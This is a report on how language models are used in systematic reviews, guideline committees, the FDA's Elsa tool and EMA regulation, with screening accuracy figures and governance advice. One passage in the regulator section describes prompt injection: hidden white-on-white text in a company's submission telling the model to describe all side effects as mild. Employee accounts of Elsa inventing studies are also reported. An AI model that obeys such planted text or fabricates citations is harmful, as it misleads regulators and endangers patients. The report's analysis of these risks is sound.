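The best-known test appears in the preprint *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*. Christian Cao, then a medical student at the University of Toronto, and colleagues posted it in June 2025 and later revised it. Their workflow, otto-SR, used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for data extraction, according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*.

The team first ran otto-SR on 32,357 records from five published reviews, taking the original reviewers' final decisions as correct. Otto-SR reached 96.7 percent recall and 97.9 percent specificity, while graduate-level researchers doing the same work reached 81.7 percent recall and 98.1 percent specificity. At those recall rates, the software would miss about 7 studies in the lung-scan search and the researchers would miss about 37. In a test of 4,495 data points from seven reviews, otto-SR extracted 93.1 percent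 correctly and the researchers 79.7 percent.

The team then re-ran and updated a whole issue of reviews from Cochrane, an international network known for its rigorous methods. The 12 reviews involved 146,276 records. In the median review, otto-SR wrongly excluded no studies. Across all 12, it found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. The extra 50 were not necessarily oversights, because the team was also updating the reviews. The main result became statistically significant in two reviews and stopped being significant in one. These changes are the most useful finding for a guideline body because they concern conclusions rather than records. A change in significance would not necessarily alter a recommendation, but it would give a committee reason to re-examine it.

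Justin Clark of Bond University complained to Nature that otto-SR "only does two of the big tasks of a review", as Price (2025) records in *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews*. The revised preprint adds risk-of-bias ratings, but people still have to design the review and write it up. *meta-pipe* points out that the study is a preprint, uses a language model as a judge in its evaluation and gives no costs. The librarian who compiled the UBC Wiki page could not assess otto-SR in July 2025 for lack of access, and the page describes it as still unreleased in 2026.

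The human benchmark also looks low. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a person screening abstracts alone has a 13 percent risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study. The researchers in the otto-SR test missed 18 percent, although Cao's conference abstract of May 2026 describes them as following the traditional method, in which two people screen. Two people should miss fewer studies than one. The topics may have been unusually hard, or the researchers inexperienced, and the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. Until someone explains the gap, the abstract's phrase "superhuman performance" is premature. The abstract also equates otto-SR's two days of work with about 12 work-years, but two people reviewed every discrepancy before the team reported the new meta-analyses,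 so the software did not produce those results unaided.

### Other tests of screening and extraction

Results elsewhere vary much more. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 1*, a scoping review of AI in health economics, compares several screening studies. Matsui and colleagues had GPT-4 screen sets of 1,381 and 3,146 records for 59 dollars. The results were excellent, but no independent team has reproduced them at scale. Tran and colleagues tested different configurations on 22,665 records, and the worst let through 10,279 irrelevant ones. Oami and colleagues tested screening on 16,669 records. The table applies each result to the committee's 10,000 records.

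| Test | Recall | Specificity | Relevant studies missed, of 200 | Records left to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otto-SR | 96.7% | 97.9% | 7 | 400 |
| Researchers in the otto-SR test | 81.7% | 98.1% | 37 | 350 |
| Matsui and colleagues | 96.2% | 99.6% | 8 | 230 |
| Oami and colleagues | 85% | 98% | 30 | 370 |
| Tran and colleagues | 81.1–96.5% | 25.8–80.4% | 7 to 38 | 2,100 to 7,500 |

In another study by Khraisha and colleagues, GPT-4 found only 42 percent of the relevant records. At that rate, the committee would miss 116 of its 200 studies. *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry* reports a similar range across the literature, with recall from about 46 to 98 percent depending on the prompt, the dataset and how reviewers set up the tool.

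*Faster but Not Truer* finds that results differ more between review topics than between models. A ministry therefore cannot assume that a figure from a review of knee surgery holds for lung scans. The paper recommends using a language model as a second screener, with a person settling disagreements. Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Using a large language model as a third reviewer*, tested GPT-5 in a more cautious role, alongside two people screening the full text of orthopaedic papers. A third reviewer saves no reading, but it can flag a study that both people overlooked.

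The models in these tests also become outdated quickly. In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues tested six models on 23 Cochrane reviews. The newest models were from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Today's models are probably better at screening abstracts, but their performance may still vary between topics, so a committee still has to test the one it plans to use.

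*ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* reports 92.4 percent agreement with human reviewers and errors in 5.2 percent of the extracted data. At that rate, a review with 1,000 data points would contain 52 errors. Fifty might be minor, such as wrong publication years, while the other two might swap the treatment and control groups in the largest trial. A committee therefore learns little from an error rate unless someone has also graded the errors by severity.

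### Cochrane's trial of two tools

Cochrane is running a study called CESAR that does grade them. It chose two commercial tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions, and stresses that this is not an endorsement. Gartlehner explains in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* that the design borrows from the adaptive trials of the pandemic, which compared several treatments with one shared control group and dropped those that failed. Review teams updating 10 to 15 Cochrane reviews do abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction in three ways: conventionally, with partial automation and with full automation. The researchers also repeat the fully automated tasks 10 times within a day to see whether the answers change, and trace how errors affect the meta-analyses and the certainty ratings.

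The researchers decided in advance when to drop a tool. In screening, they drop it if its measured recall is below 80 percent, or if the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval (the range of values compatible with the data) is below 95 percent. For example, a tool that finds 18 of 20 relevant studies has a recall of 90 percent, but with so few studies the interval extends well above 95 percent, so the tool stays in. If it finds 180 of 200, recall is still 90 percent, but the interval ends at about 94 percent, so the researchers drop it. In data extraction, they drop a tool if more than 3 percent of its output contains major errors, meaning errors that could lead to wrong conclusions.

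The recall thresholds come from a survey of what people in the field expect of AI. They are a reasonable start, but they reflect what the profession will tolerate, not the point at which missing studies begin to change recommendations. The researchers also used a small convenience sample of reviews. Gartlehner discloses that RTI International, one of his two employers, holds equity in Nested Knowledge, and that he has no personal interest in either tool. Cochrane expects results in the second half of 2026.

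### Appraising and interpreting studies

CESAR leaves out risk of bias, where a right answer is harder to define. For randomised trials, Cochrane's RoB 2 tool covers five possible sources of bias, such as missing data. Reviewers use it to rate each trial as low risk, some concerns or high risk.

*Human Versus Artificial Intelligence* compared ChatGPT-4o's risk-of-bias ratings of 84 trials with those of Cochrane authors. The model never confused low risk with high risk, but it rated 19 of the 52 "some concerns" trials as high risk. Sixty of the 84 trials came from a single review of exercise for Parkinson's disease, so the result may not hold for drug trials. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, the models' overall rating matched Cochrane's in 57.5 percent of trials for the effect of assigning people to a treatment, and in 70 percent for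 the effect of sticking to it. The models did worst at judging whether departures from the planned treatment had biased the result, which often requires knowing how clinicians behave in practice.

The otto-SR team reports much better figures from 345 studies. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.98 for randomised trials, 0.95 for observational studies rated on the Newcastle-Ottawa scale, and 0.74 for studies of diagnostic tests. These figures are not directly comparable with percentages of matching ratings, because the statistic, Gwet's AC2, can give partial credit for near misses. The reference ratings also differ, because the otto-SR team had reviewers re-examine the original ratings before using them. Published ratings can be doubtful. On selective reporting of results, the models in the 57.5 percent study matched that study's own reviewers 93.8 percent of the time but Cochrane's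 reviewers only 73.8 percent of the time, so the two groups of reviewers must have disagreed on at least a fifth of the ratings.

An overly strict rating can still do harm. Many guideline bodies use the GRADE system, which rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and reviewers lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistent results, imprecise estimates, indirect evidence (such as trials in a different population) or signs that some studies went unpublished. If software marks a third of the middling trials as being at high risk of bias, the certainty may drop a level and the committee may not recommend scans that would have saved lives.

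Interpretation has had even less testing. Thomas and Hair warn in one of their slides that "summarisation is not synthesis". A model can accurately summarise two trials with conflicting results but fail to identify that one recruited mostly heavy smokers, which may explain the conflict.

### What the standard-setters require

The most detailed guidance is Responsible use of AI in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE). More than 30 authors from evidence organisations around the world developed it, starting from a survey with 164 responses. Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence back its aims and set terms for their own authors in a position statement by Flemyng and colleagues. Authors may use AI if they can show that it will not compromise the rigour or integrity of the review, and they remain responsible for the whole review. They must declare any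 AI that makes or suggests a judgement, including a GRADE rating or a sentence about what the evidence implies for decisions. They generally don't need to declare help with spelling and grammar. In the declaration, they must give the tool's name, version and date, justify its use and disclose any interests they have in it.

RAISE also sorts uses by task, as an excerpt that Cochrane published in 2026 shows:

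- Reviewers may use the output directly when software groups papers by topic or suggests extra search terms. AI search agents are acceptable for a first look at the literature but not for the formal search.
- A person must check everything a language model writes when it proposes review questions or drafts a protocol.
- For screening, extraction and quality appraisal, the team must show that the tool performs adequately within that particular review.

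RAISE has two further categories, for exploratory uses and for uses that it rules out. Requiring teams to test a tool within each review is sensible because topics vary, but it takes time. A team with 800 records to screen might spend longer testing the tool than reading the records. Flemyng and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the team to decide whether the gain is worth the effort. RAISE also sets no minimum level of performance, and Thomas and Hair concede that the field has no consensus on what is acceptable.

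The Guidelines International Network, an association of guideline organisations, published eight principles in 2025: transparency, planning in advance, additionality (the tool should add something), credibility, ethics, accountability, compliance and evaluation. They cover all guideline work, including what happens after the review is finished, so they are broader than RAISE but less help to somebody choosing a screening tool.

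Much of the evidence that HTA agencies appraise comes from manufacturers, who may have used AI to prepare it. In a 2024 position statement, NICE asked those who submit evidence to declare and justify their use of AI, left them responsible for the content, and said that AI should support people rather than replace them. *Advancing the use of artificial intelligence in health technology assessment activities* (Trowman, Boysen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a meeting of 94 delegates in Portugal in January 2025. Some agencies gave their staff no access to generative AI, while others were experimenting with it or building their own tools. Delegates favoured matching oversight to risk, from checking a sample of routine output to outright prohibition, and agreed that AI should not replace committee deliberations. Half the member organisations were companies, so this agreement included firms that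 stand to gain from faster appraisals.

### From evidence to a decision

The second part of GRADE, the Evidence-to-Decision framework, lists the questions a panel should answer between reading the review and making a recommendation. It shows where a tool's contribution ends. The table groups the questions and applies them to lung scans.

| Question | What a tool can prepare | What the panel still judges |
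|---|---|---|
| Is the problem a priority? | Numbers of cases and deaths | Whether lung cancer comes before other claims on the budget |
| How large are the benefits and harms? | Estimates per 1,000 people scanned | Whether each effect is trivial, small, moderate or large |
| How certain is the evidence? | Draft ratings, with the data behind them | Whether a flaw is serious enough to lower the rating |
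| How much do people value each outcome? | A summary of studies of patients' preferences | Whether smokers differ enough in their views to affect the advice |
| Do the benefits outweigh the harms? | Both sets of estimates, side by side | How many unnecessary operations one prevented death justifies |
| What does it cost, and is it worth it? | Calculations from the cost model | Whether the assumptions are believable and the price acceptable |
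| Is it fair, acceptable and feasible? | Breakdowns by income and region | Whether a gap between groups is tolerable, and whether clinics could cope |

The panel then recommends for or against the programme and says whether the recommendation is strong or conditional. A strong recommendation for the programme means nearly everyone in the target group should get the scan, while a conditional one leaves room for people to choose differently after talking to a doctor.

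Some of these judgements look like measurements. If scans prevent three deaths per 1,000 people, a language model may well draft "moderate benefit". The number comes from the trials, but "moderate" is a judgement about how much those deaths matter, and a busy panel could easily approve both together. Staff can avoid this by giving members the estimates with the judgement boxes left blank. If a tool has to suggest a certainty rating, members can record their own before they see it.

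None of the tests above measured how well a tool answers the questions in the right-hand column. Researchers could at least compare a model's judgements of certainty with those of several independent panels. But agreement with past panels on the balance of benefits and harms would show only that the model had learned their priorities.

### Living reviews and committees that meet twice a year

AI suits the living reviews that WHO recommends, because the question and the inclusion criteria are already settled. Otto-SR's developers say they updated one review in 20 minutes. Clark, despite his criticism, told Nature in 2025 that software would probably add studies to existing reviews automatically within a couple of years. Members of the HTA forum that Trowman and colleagues describe hoped for "living" or even "real-time" HTA.

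A committee that meets every six months cannot reconsider its advice every time a trial appears. It needs a rule for when to meet early, preferably based on whether new evidence could change the recommendation. Suppose members agree that scanning is worthwhile if it prevents at least two deaths per 1,000 people, and the current estimate is three. If a new trial lowered the estimate to 2.8, the committee could wait until its next meeting, but it would need to meet early if the estimate fell to 1.8. The rule should also cover harms and certainty, since a trial could leave the estimate of deaths prevented unchanged but double the estimate of unnecessary operations.

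Statistical significance is a poor trigger when analysts test repeatedly. If scans had no effect and analysts ran the usual test, with its 5 percent false-alarm rate, after each of 10 equal batches of data, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 19 percent. Analysts can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each test, but they have to plan the correction before the updates begin.

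Between committee meetings, the published recommendation may not match the latest evidence. A doctor who opens the guideline in March should be able to see that the committee last considered the evidence in November, that one large trial has appeared since, and whether that trial met the rule for an early meeting. In health technology assessment, manufacturers and patient groups also need a chance to comment on new evidence before it changes the advice. This consultation can easily take longer than the update.

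The tool may also change. If a supplier replaces the underlying model in June, the recall that the committee measured in January applies only to the old version, and the team has to repeat its test as well as continue routine checks. CESAR's 10 repetitions within a single day show only whether the version in use that day gives consistent answers.

Frequent changes to recommendations also disrupt health services. A service that has bought scanners and trained radiographers cannot stop a programme and restart it a few months later. A committee may therefore reasonably require stronger evidence to reverse a recommendation than to make one, provided it sets that standard before it knows the next trial's results.

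## Fitting a language model into a medicines regulator's daily work

A guideline committee can adopt a tool for one task, such as screening papers, and test it on that task before relying on it. In June 2025 the FDA instead gave all its staff a general-purpose language model called Elsa, which they can use for anything from summarising side effects to writing code. Public information about Elsa comes from the agency's press releases, employees who spoke to reporters anonymously and officials' conference talks. The case is therefore better evidence of how hard such a tool is to install than of how well it works.

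### From a pilot to a data platform

In May 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, announced that scientific reviewers had finished a pilot of generative AI, and he gave every part of the agency until 30 June to adopt it. The FDA released no results from the pilot, only enthusiastic statements from those involved. Jinzhong Liu, a deputy director in the drugs centre, said tasks that used to take three days now took minutes. The leaders of the rollout were Sridhar Mantha, from the drugs centre, and Jeremy Walsh, whom the agency had just hired as its first chief AI officer, according to Akin Gump's *FDA and HHS Appoint AI Chiefs* (2025).

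Elsa launched on 2 June, four weeks before the deadline. The FDA said staff were already using it to speed up reviews of trial protocols and to choose sites for inspection. Al-Faruque (2025) reported mixed first reactions that week in *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*. One reviewer uploaded test reports, asked questions about them, checked the answers and found two minor mistakes. Two senior officials asked general questions and got worse answers. Elsa, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude, named the previous commissioner as the current one because its public data ended in April 2024. The reviewer probably got better answers because the information was in the uploaded documents.

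Later that month Walsh told a conference that Elsa "can't hallucinate". He then explained to RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs, that he meant only searches of document libraries, where the software has to cite its sources. Without a library, it could fabricate like any other language model. Even the narrower claim is too strong, because although a citation shows a reviewer where to look, the software can still misreport the document or leave out an important side effect.

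In July, CNN reported that three employees had seen Elsa invent studies or misrepresent real ones. "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable," one said, as quoted in Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*. Elsa also lacked access to many of the documents reviewers needed and, according to Futurism's account of the CNN report, could not answer basic questions such as how many times a company had filed for approval. Makary responded that staff did not have to use AI, according to NBC Palm Springs' *FDA's AI Tool for Drug Approval Faces Accuracy Concerns* (2025). Three employees' accounts cannot establish an error rate for an agency of thousands, but they are consistent with what Walsh had already conceded about the tool.

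On 1 December 2025 the FDA gave all employees agentic AI, meaning software that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal. The agency suggested using it for reviews before approval, safety monitoring afterwards, inspections and running meetings. Use remained voluntary, and staff had two months to build their own agents for a competition. *FDA in Flux* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, commented that quality controls "remain murky".

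The biggest change came on 6 May 2026, when the FDA launched Elsa 4.0 and a data platform called HALO (Harmonized AI & Lifecycle Operations for Data). HALO combines more than 40 separate systems and data sources. Elsa 4.0 can generate documents, draw charts, search the web and run agents that staff design. Walsh said employees had previously brought their documents to Elsa, but "now, Elsa sits on top of our data".

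The people who had pushed for all this soon left. Makary resigned that month, and Walsh and Mantha had gone by late July. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) quotes Tala Fakhouri, a specialist in AI and regulatory strategy, as saying that it was now unclear who led and governed the agency-wide work. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said AI remained a top priority. In September the agency appointed Jared Seehafer as its first deputy commissioner for technology and AI. According to *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI* (Al-Faruque, 2026), Seehafer had joined the agency as an adviser a year earlier and had previously run a company that makes quality-management software. His experience with quality management is useful to the agency, whose own quality controls are not visible to outsiders.

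In mid-November 2026, the Senate had still not confirmed Heidi Overton, President Trump's nominee for FDA commissioner. The agency's web page on AI now calls it "Super Intelligence", as an executive order requires, but still presents the tools as help for employees.

### What the agency claims and what others have measured

The Decoder's *FDA bets on AI and cloud monitoring for clinical trials* reports that, according to Walsh in April 2026, more than 80 percent of the agency's staff used generative AI, up from about 1 percent in early 2025. It also reports that administrative tasks that used to take ten days took 20 minutes in early pilots.

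If those were ten working days of eight hours, the work went 240 times faster. This is believable for some jobs, such as collecting papers from a dozen separate systems, which may take ten days because most of that time goes on waiting for other people to reply. It would not be believable for a whole drug review, and the agency does not claim that. The important missing detail is whether the 20 minutes include checking the result.

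Officials gave more figures at the Food and Drug Law Institute's conference in May 2026. Two law firms that advise drug companies reported the figures, Turow in *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* and Hogan Lovells in *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*. The table lists these and earlier claims, along with what a reader would need to know to judge them.

| Claim | Who made it | What it leaves open |
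|---|---|---|
| A job of two or three days takes six minutes | Makary, quoting one reviewer, June 2025 | Which job, and how long checking took |
| Ten days of administrative work take 20 minutes | The agency, about early pilots | Which tasks, how many, and whether the time includes checking |
| More than 80 percent of staff use generative AI | Walsh, April 2026 | How often, and for what |
| More than 90 percent of reviewers use AI tools to speed up approvals | Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr, April 2026 | Whether approvals became faster because of it |
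| AI-assisted redaction is 98 percent accurate | Officials, May 2026 | 98 percent of what |
| Staff handle document requests about 85 percent more efficiently | Tiffany Branch, a senior administrator, May 2026 | How the agency measured efficiency |

The redaction figure has the same weakness as overall accuracy in screening papers. When someone requests documents under the Freedom of Information Act, the FDA has to black out trade secrets before releasing them. If only 2 percent of the passages are confidential, software that blacked out nothing would also score 98 percent. Officials would need to report the share of confidential passages the software caught.

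The usage figures are more informative, at least about popularity. Walsh told RAPS that about 6,000 employees a week were using Elsa in its first month, and few people would keep returning to a voluntary tool they found useless. But that figure doesn't distinguish employees who ask it to polish an email from those who ask it to summarise the deaths in a trial.

No outside body appears to have published a comparison of the FDA's review times or error rates with and without Elsa. Most of the independent evidence is employees' accounts, which describe errors ranging from two minor mistakes to invented studies. Julie Tierney, a former FDA official, says in Pharmaceutical Executive's *AI at the FDA* (2026) that the agency has been only partly transparent about its AI rollouts. Developers of screening tools for evidence reviews have at least published recall figures that others can dispute. The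 FDA could match them by randomly assigning similar tasks to reviewers with and without Elsa, then publishing the total hours spent, including checking, and the number of serious errors.

### The time that checking takes

One employee told CNN that AI was supposed to save time but that the extra vigilance wasted a lot of it. A hypothetical example shows how a tool can save or waste time. Suppose a reviewer needs eight hours to summarise a long safety report by hand. A tool produces a draft in half an hour, and the reviewer can then check all of it against the report or only a few passages.

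| Method | Drafting | Checking | Total | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 8 hours | Included | 8 hours | None |
| Tool with full checking | 0.5 hours | 5 hours | 5.5 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Tool with spot checks | 0.5 hours | 1 hour | 1.5 hours | 6.5 hours |

The tool saves 2.5 hours per summary if the reviewer checks everything. Doing only spot checks saves another four hours, so more than 60 percent of the largest possible saving comes from checking less. In a 40-hour week, the reviewer could finish five summaries by hand, seven using the tool with full checking, or 26 using it with spot checks. A manager who judges reviewers by the number of summaries they finish will favour those who only spot-check, and those who check properly will look slow.

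The harm from checking less is harder to see. Suppose that ten of every 100 drafts contain a serious error, and that full checking catches nine of them but spot checks catch only three. Over 100 summaries, spot checks save 400 more hours than full checking and let through six more serious errors. That might be acceptable for summaries of old meeting minutes but terrible for summaries of liver damage in a trial. The hours saved appear in this month's figures, but an error about liver damage may take years to surface and may never be traced to the summary.

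Spot checks can also miss some kinds of error. Steven Musser, who oversees food research at the FDA, warned the conference that an AI tool may report that 100 papers find a substance dangerous and three do not, without assessing which studies are sound. A reviewer who spot-checked the count would find it correct, even if the three papers were the only sound ones.

A regulator can reduce the temptation to skip checks by making full checks quicker. If each sentence in the draft linked to the exact passage behind it, full checking might take two hours instead of five, and the reviewer would save 5.5 hours in total without skipping anything. Links help much less with omissions, because a reviewer has to read the report to notice what the draft left out. If an approval may depend on the report, it could be quicker overall for the reviewer to read it first and then use the tool to look for missed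 points.

### Scattered files and trade secrets

In its first year, Elsa was least useful for work that required files from several systems. Officials told the conference that FDA staff used to spend about half their time gathering the guidance, regulatory history and company submissions they needed for a review. A tool that summarises uploaded files still leaves staff to do most of that gathering. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) gives the example of someone reviewing a new surgical implant, who may need earlier internal files, clearances of similar devices, trial results and injury reports, each from a different system. HALO lets the reviewer query them together.

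A tool that can read only uploaded files has too little information, but one connected to a shared data platform can spread its mistakes widely. When Elsa could read only uploaded files, a mistake usually affected one conversation. Athni points out that an error in retrieving or combining data from a shared platform can pass into later stages of a review. If an early summary attributes an injury to the wrong implant, for instance, someone may copy the mistake into a chart, a memo and a draft decision, which would then appear to confirm one another.

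Joining the data also weakens a protection for trade secrets. The FDA is not allowed to use one company's application to inform its review of another's. Before HALO, the awkward old systems helped keep applications apart, because an employee had to make an effort to look in the wrong one. Turow warns that users of a joined system could combine files by accident, and that the company whose secrets leaked might never find out.

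The FDA's usual reassurance is that its models do not train on data from industry. Excluding that data prevents one kind of leak, in which a model trained on a company's file later reproduces part of it for somebody else. It does not prevent leaks through retrieval, in which software searches stored documents and adds the relevant passages to the question sent to the model. A reviewer might ask which warning signs of liver damage the agency has accepted in the past and receive an answer drawn from a competing company's confidential file, even though the model never trained on it.

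Officials say that HALO separates data by centre and that other software controls access between centres. That would keep a food inspector out of drug files, but the drugs centre handles rival drugs for the same disease, so a reviewer there could still see a competitor's files. A regulator could limit searches to the current application and public documents unless a reviewer gives a reason to look further, though reviewers would then find fewer useful precedents. Experienced reviewers already remember old applications, so the separation between applications was never perfect, but a search across 40 systems can retrieve more than any reviewer remembers.

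### Security approval and dependence on a supplier

Security officials have to approve a cloud service before an agency can put company secrets into it. Elsa runs in a Google environment with FedRAMP High approval, the strictest tier of the US government's standard security review for cloud services. The review covers data protection, so a model running in an approved service can still make up studies.

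Security concerns have also limited what the tool can do. Elsa launched with public information that was 14 months old and no internet connection to update it. Walsh called a connection a big security risk because the system might expose confidential documents, and in June 2025 he doubted that Elsa would ever have one. Version 4.0 does offer web search, however. The FDA describes this as access to "refreshed secure web data" and says Elsa is not connected to the internet, which presumably means staff search a controlled copy of web pages. Even a few days' delay in updating that copy could matter if a foreign regulator has just withdrawn a drug.

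The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, also warns staff that text they paste into a language model may contain hidden instructions that change its behaviour. A regulator's work consists largely of reading documents written by companies that want a particular answer. A company could tell the model to describe all side effects as mild, using white text on a white page that a person reading the file wouldn't see. Most companies would never risk this, but some already run their submissions through AI tools before filing to see what the FDA's software is likely to flag, and Turow advises others to do the same. This may simply make submissions clearer, but it could also lead companies to polish their files for the software without strengthening weak evidence.

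After the launch, the FDA replaced Claude with Google's Gemini as Elsa's underlying model, according to Athni, who gives no date or reason. After such a switch, staff may have to rewrite saved instructions and agents, and, as with a screening tool, earlier tests no longer apply. For example, the reviewer who found only two mistakes in June 2025 was testing the Claude version. Elsa now uses Google's model in Google's cloud, so the FDA would have to replace both to leave Google.

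Very few agencies could afford to build a model of this quality, so most will always depend on a supplier. They can still keep their test questions, instructions and logs in a form that works with another supplier's product. The FDA has taken one step towards this with REN Bench, an automated system that compares a language model's output with the agency's own data. The agency owns the test, so staff can repeat it on a new supplier's model. Turow's account of the officials' talks gives no scores, so companies and patients cannot tell how Elsa performs on REN Bench.

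### Versions that change and records that last

The FDA went from Elsa 1.0 to 4.0 in 11 months. A ten-month review that began at the launch would have run through at least two upgrades. Suppose a reviewer summarises the first half of a company's safety data in September and the second half in February, after an upgrade. If the second summary lists more side effects, the drug may have harmed more patients in the later trials, or the new version may be better at finding side effects. The reviewer would have to summarise both halves with the same version to find out.

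An agency can freeze one version of the model for each review, but then reviewers have to work with faults that engineers have already fixed, and the supplier may withdraw the old version. If it upgrades everyone at once, it has to repeat its tests and decide which unfinished work to redo. A sensible compromise would be to freeze the version for analyses that support the decision and upgrade everything else. Even a frozen version can give different answers to the same question, as Musser acknowledged, so reviewers should save the answer rather than rely on running the query again.

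A useful record would contain the question, the version, the passages the software retrieved, the answer and the changes a person made. According to Mantha, the FDA connects its models to data through the Model Context Protocol, a technical standard that lets the agency trace where information came from. This tracing covers the retrieved passages but doesn't show whether the reviewer read them.

Such records matter most when a company disputes a finding. FDA officials had said publicly that the agency did not use AI for enforcement or external communications, but at the conference, officials acknowledged using it in connection with warning letters about drug advertising. A company that receives one of these letters can reasonably ask whether a person found the misleading claim or merely approved a machine's finding, and without a record of the work the agency may be unable to answer. Federal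 rules on agencies' use of AI specify some of what officials must document. Keeping everything also creates work, because the logs will contain many trade secrets that staff must protect and, if someone requests the documents, redact.

### Training, and the people who check

Walsh said that the FDA had given staff training, guidance and pop-up reminders to verify Elsa's output. Officials told the conference that testing the wording of questions was part of quality control, and that both the agency and industry were still learning how to write good questions. Employees have to learn, for example, that "Summarise the safety data" leaves the choice of what is important to the model, while "List every death, with the page number" produces an answer a colleague can check quickly. Branch acknowledged that some staff were sceptical and others feared for their jobs. The scepticism may be useful,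 since reviewers who suspect that Elsa has invented a study are more likely to look it up.

Training does not give reviewers more time. HHS dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025, two months before Elsa launched, and began rehiring some of them in May. Athni notes that sudden cuts like these could leave the agency unable to verify its tools' output consistently, and that reviewers could also lose their skills more gradually. The staff shortage has continued, with more than 1,000 vacancies by November 2026, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026).

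The summary example shows how quickly a staff cut can leave too little time for checking. Ten people working 40 hours a week can write 50 summaries by hand. With the tool and full checking, the same 50 take 275 hours, which seven people can manage. If the agency cuts the team to five, it has 200 hours left, too few to check all 50 fully. Spot checks would take only 75 hours. The team would still finish on time, so managers couldn't tell from its output that full checking had stopped.

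Makary said the agency's savings from consolidation, at least $120 million a year, would help pay for rehiring up to 3,000 scientists. That is $40,000 each for 3,000 people, so the agency would need much more money from elsewhere. But the plan was right that the agency needs them, because a regulator that uses the time saved by AI to cut reviewers loses the people who make the tool safe to use.

Walsh defended Elsa in June 2025 by saying that work at the FDA passes through several layers of staff, so there was little chance of anything going out that "hasn't been reviewed by a lot of eyes". This safeguard works if the layers check different things. If a reviewer, a team leader and a division director all sign off after reading the same AI summary, and none of them opens the trial report, nobody has checked the summary against its source.

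The FDA said in its May 2026 announcement that human experts verify "all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". Taken literally, that means full checking, the slowest way to use the tool in the example. Full checking is hard to reconcile with a drop from ten days to 20 minutes unless the tasks were very easy to check. Officials also said that AI does not make regulatory decisions today, but they would not rule out its doing so in the future.

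### The European approach

European regulators had written rules for staff nine months before Elsa appeared. EMA's *Guiding principles on the use of large language models in regulatory science* (2024) applies across the European medicines regulatory network, including the national agencies, and contains 12 recommendations for individual users and four for their organisations.

The document first advises staff to find out whether their organisation controls the model or an outside company might keep what they type, and to adapt their questions accordingly. They should remove personal data, trade secrets and passwords. The more harm an error could cause, the more thoroughly they should check the output. Asking the model to use only the documents provided and to quote exact sentences makes full checking easier. Staff should also report seriously wrong output to a designated team, such as a summary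 of a contract dispute that turns criticism into support. A reader would not suspect that error from the summary alone, so the summary has to be checked against the source.

Some of the advice is weaker, such as the recommendation to ask a model to confirm its own answer. A model that has invented a study may well confirm that the study exists. Employees told CNN that Elsa apologised when they challenged its false citations, which at least prompted a check, but a model can also apologise for a correct answer. Looking up the study is a far better test. The principles also ask staff only to "consider" disclosing that a language model wrote most of a text, whereas EMA's (2024) one-page factsheet for the same staff tells them to disclose it. The FDA's public statements about Elsa do not describe an equivalent practice.

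The principles let each agency decide which uses to permit and what training to require. They also do not set how many hours staff should spend checking a given task. A hurried assessor in Europe therefore faces the same temptation to skimp on checking as one in the United States. The principles would help a conscientious manager to resist this, since they tie checking to risk, but they do not prevent a manager from judging assessors by the number of summaries they produce.

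EMA has also built narrower tools. Its Scientific Explorer, launched in March 2024, at first helped staff search the agency's past scientific advice to companies. In March 2026 EMA extended it to information on first applications to market human medicines, including public assessment reports. Only approved users within the network can open it. A search tool like this leads assessors to precedents that they then read themselves, so its errors are mostly missed documents rather than invented ones, but it saves less work than a tool that writes the summary. EMA's web page *Artificial intelligence* gives no figures for accuracy or time saved. The European approach is therefore more cautious on paper than the American one, but no better measured.

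*Data and AI in medicines regulation* (2026), from the HMA/EMA Network Data Steering Group, sets out plans for the next three years. The network intends to train staff in AI, pilot a group in which they exchange well-tested questions, help national agencies share tools, and deploy AI assistants. It will also revise the 2024 principles, which need updating because they were written for a person who chooses a document, types a question and reads the answer. AI agents working across a joined database select the documents themselves and may take several steps before anyone sees a result. Telling staff to check the output is then not enough, because a mistake in an earlier step can lead to a well-sourced answer to the wrong question.

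## Using AI to read public consultations and write policy documents

A health ministry that holds a public consultation may receive conflicting answers from 100,000 people, and has to turn them into a document that ministers can use. Language models can sort the answers and draft the document, but they may leave out an important objection when sorting or cite a source that does not exist when drafting.

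### What the law asks of a consultation

In *Moseley*, a 2014 case about council tax support in London, the UK Supreme Court gave three reasons for consulting people. People may tell the public body something it did not know, they are less likely to feel unjustly treated if it has heard them, and in a democracy they should take part in decisions that affect them. The court also endorsed four rules that the barrister Stephen Sedley had proposed in a 1985 case about school closures. A public body must consult while it can still change its mind, explain its proposal well enough for people to respond intelligently, give them enough time, and conscientiously take their responses into account when it decides.

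Ministers do not have to read every response themselves. In a 2005 case about a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava, the Court of Appeal accepted that a minister could rely on officials' summaries, provided they left out nothing the minister was legally bound to consider. By that reasoning, a minister can probably rely on a summary that software helped to write. But if the software leaves out a point the minister had to consider, the decision is open to challenge, even if the rest of the summary is accurate.

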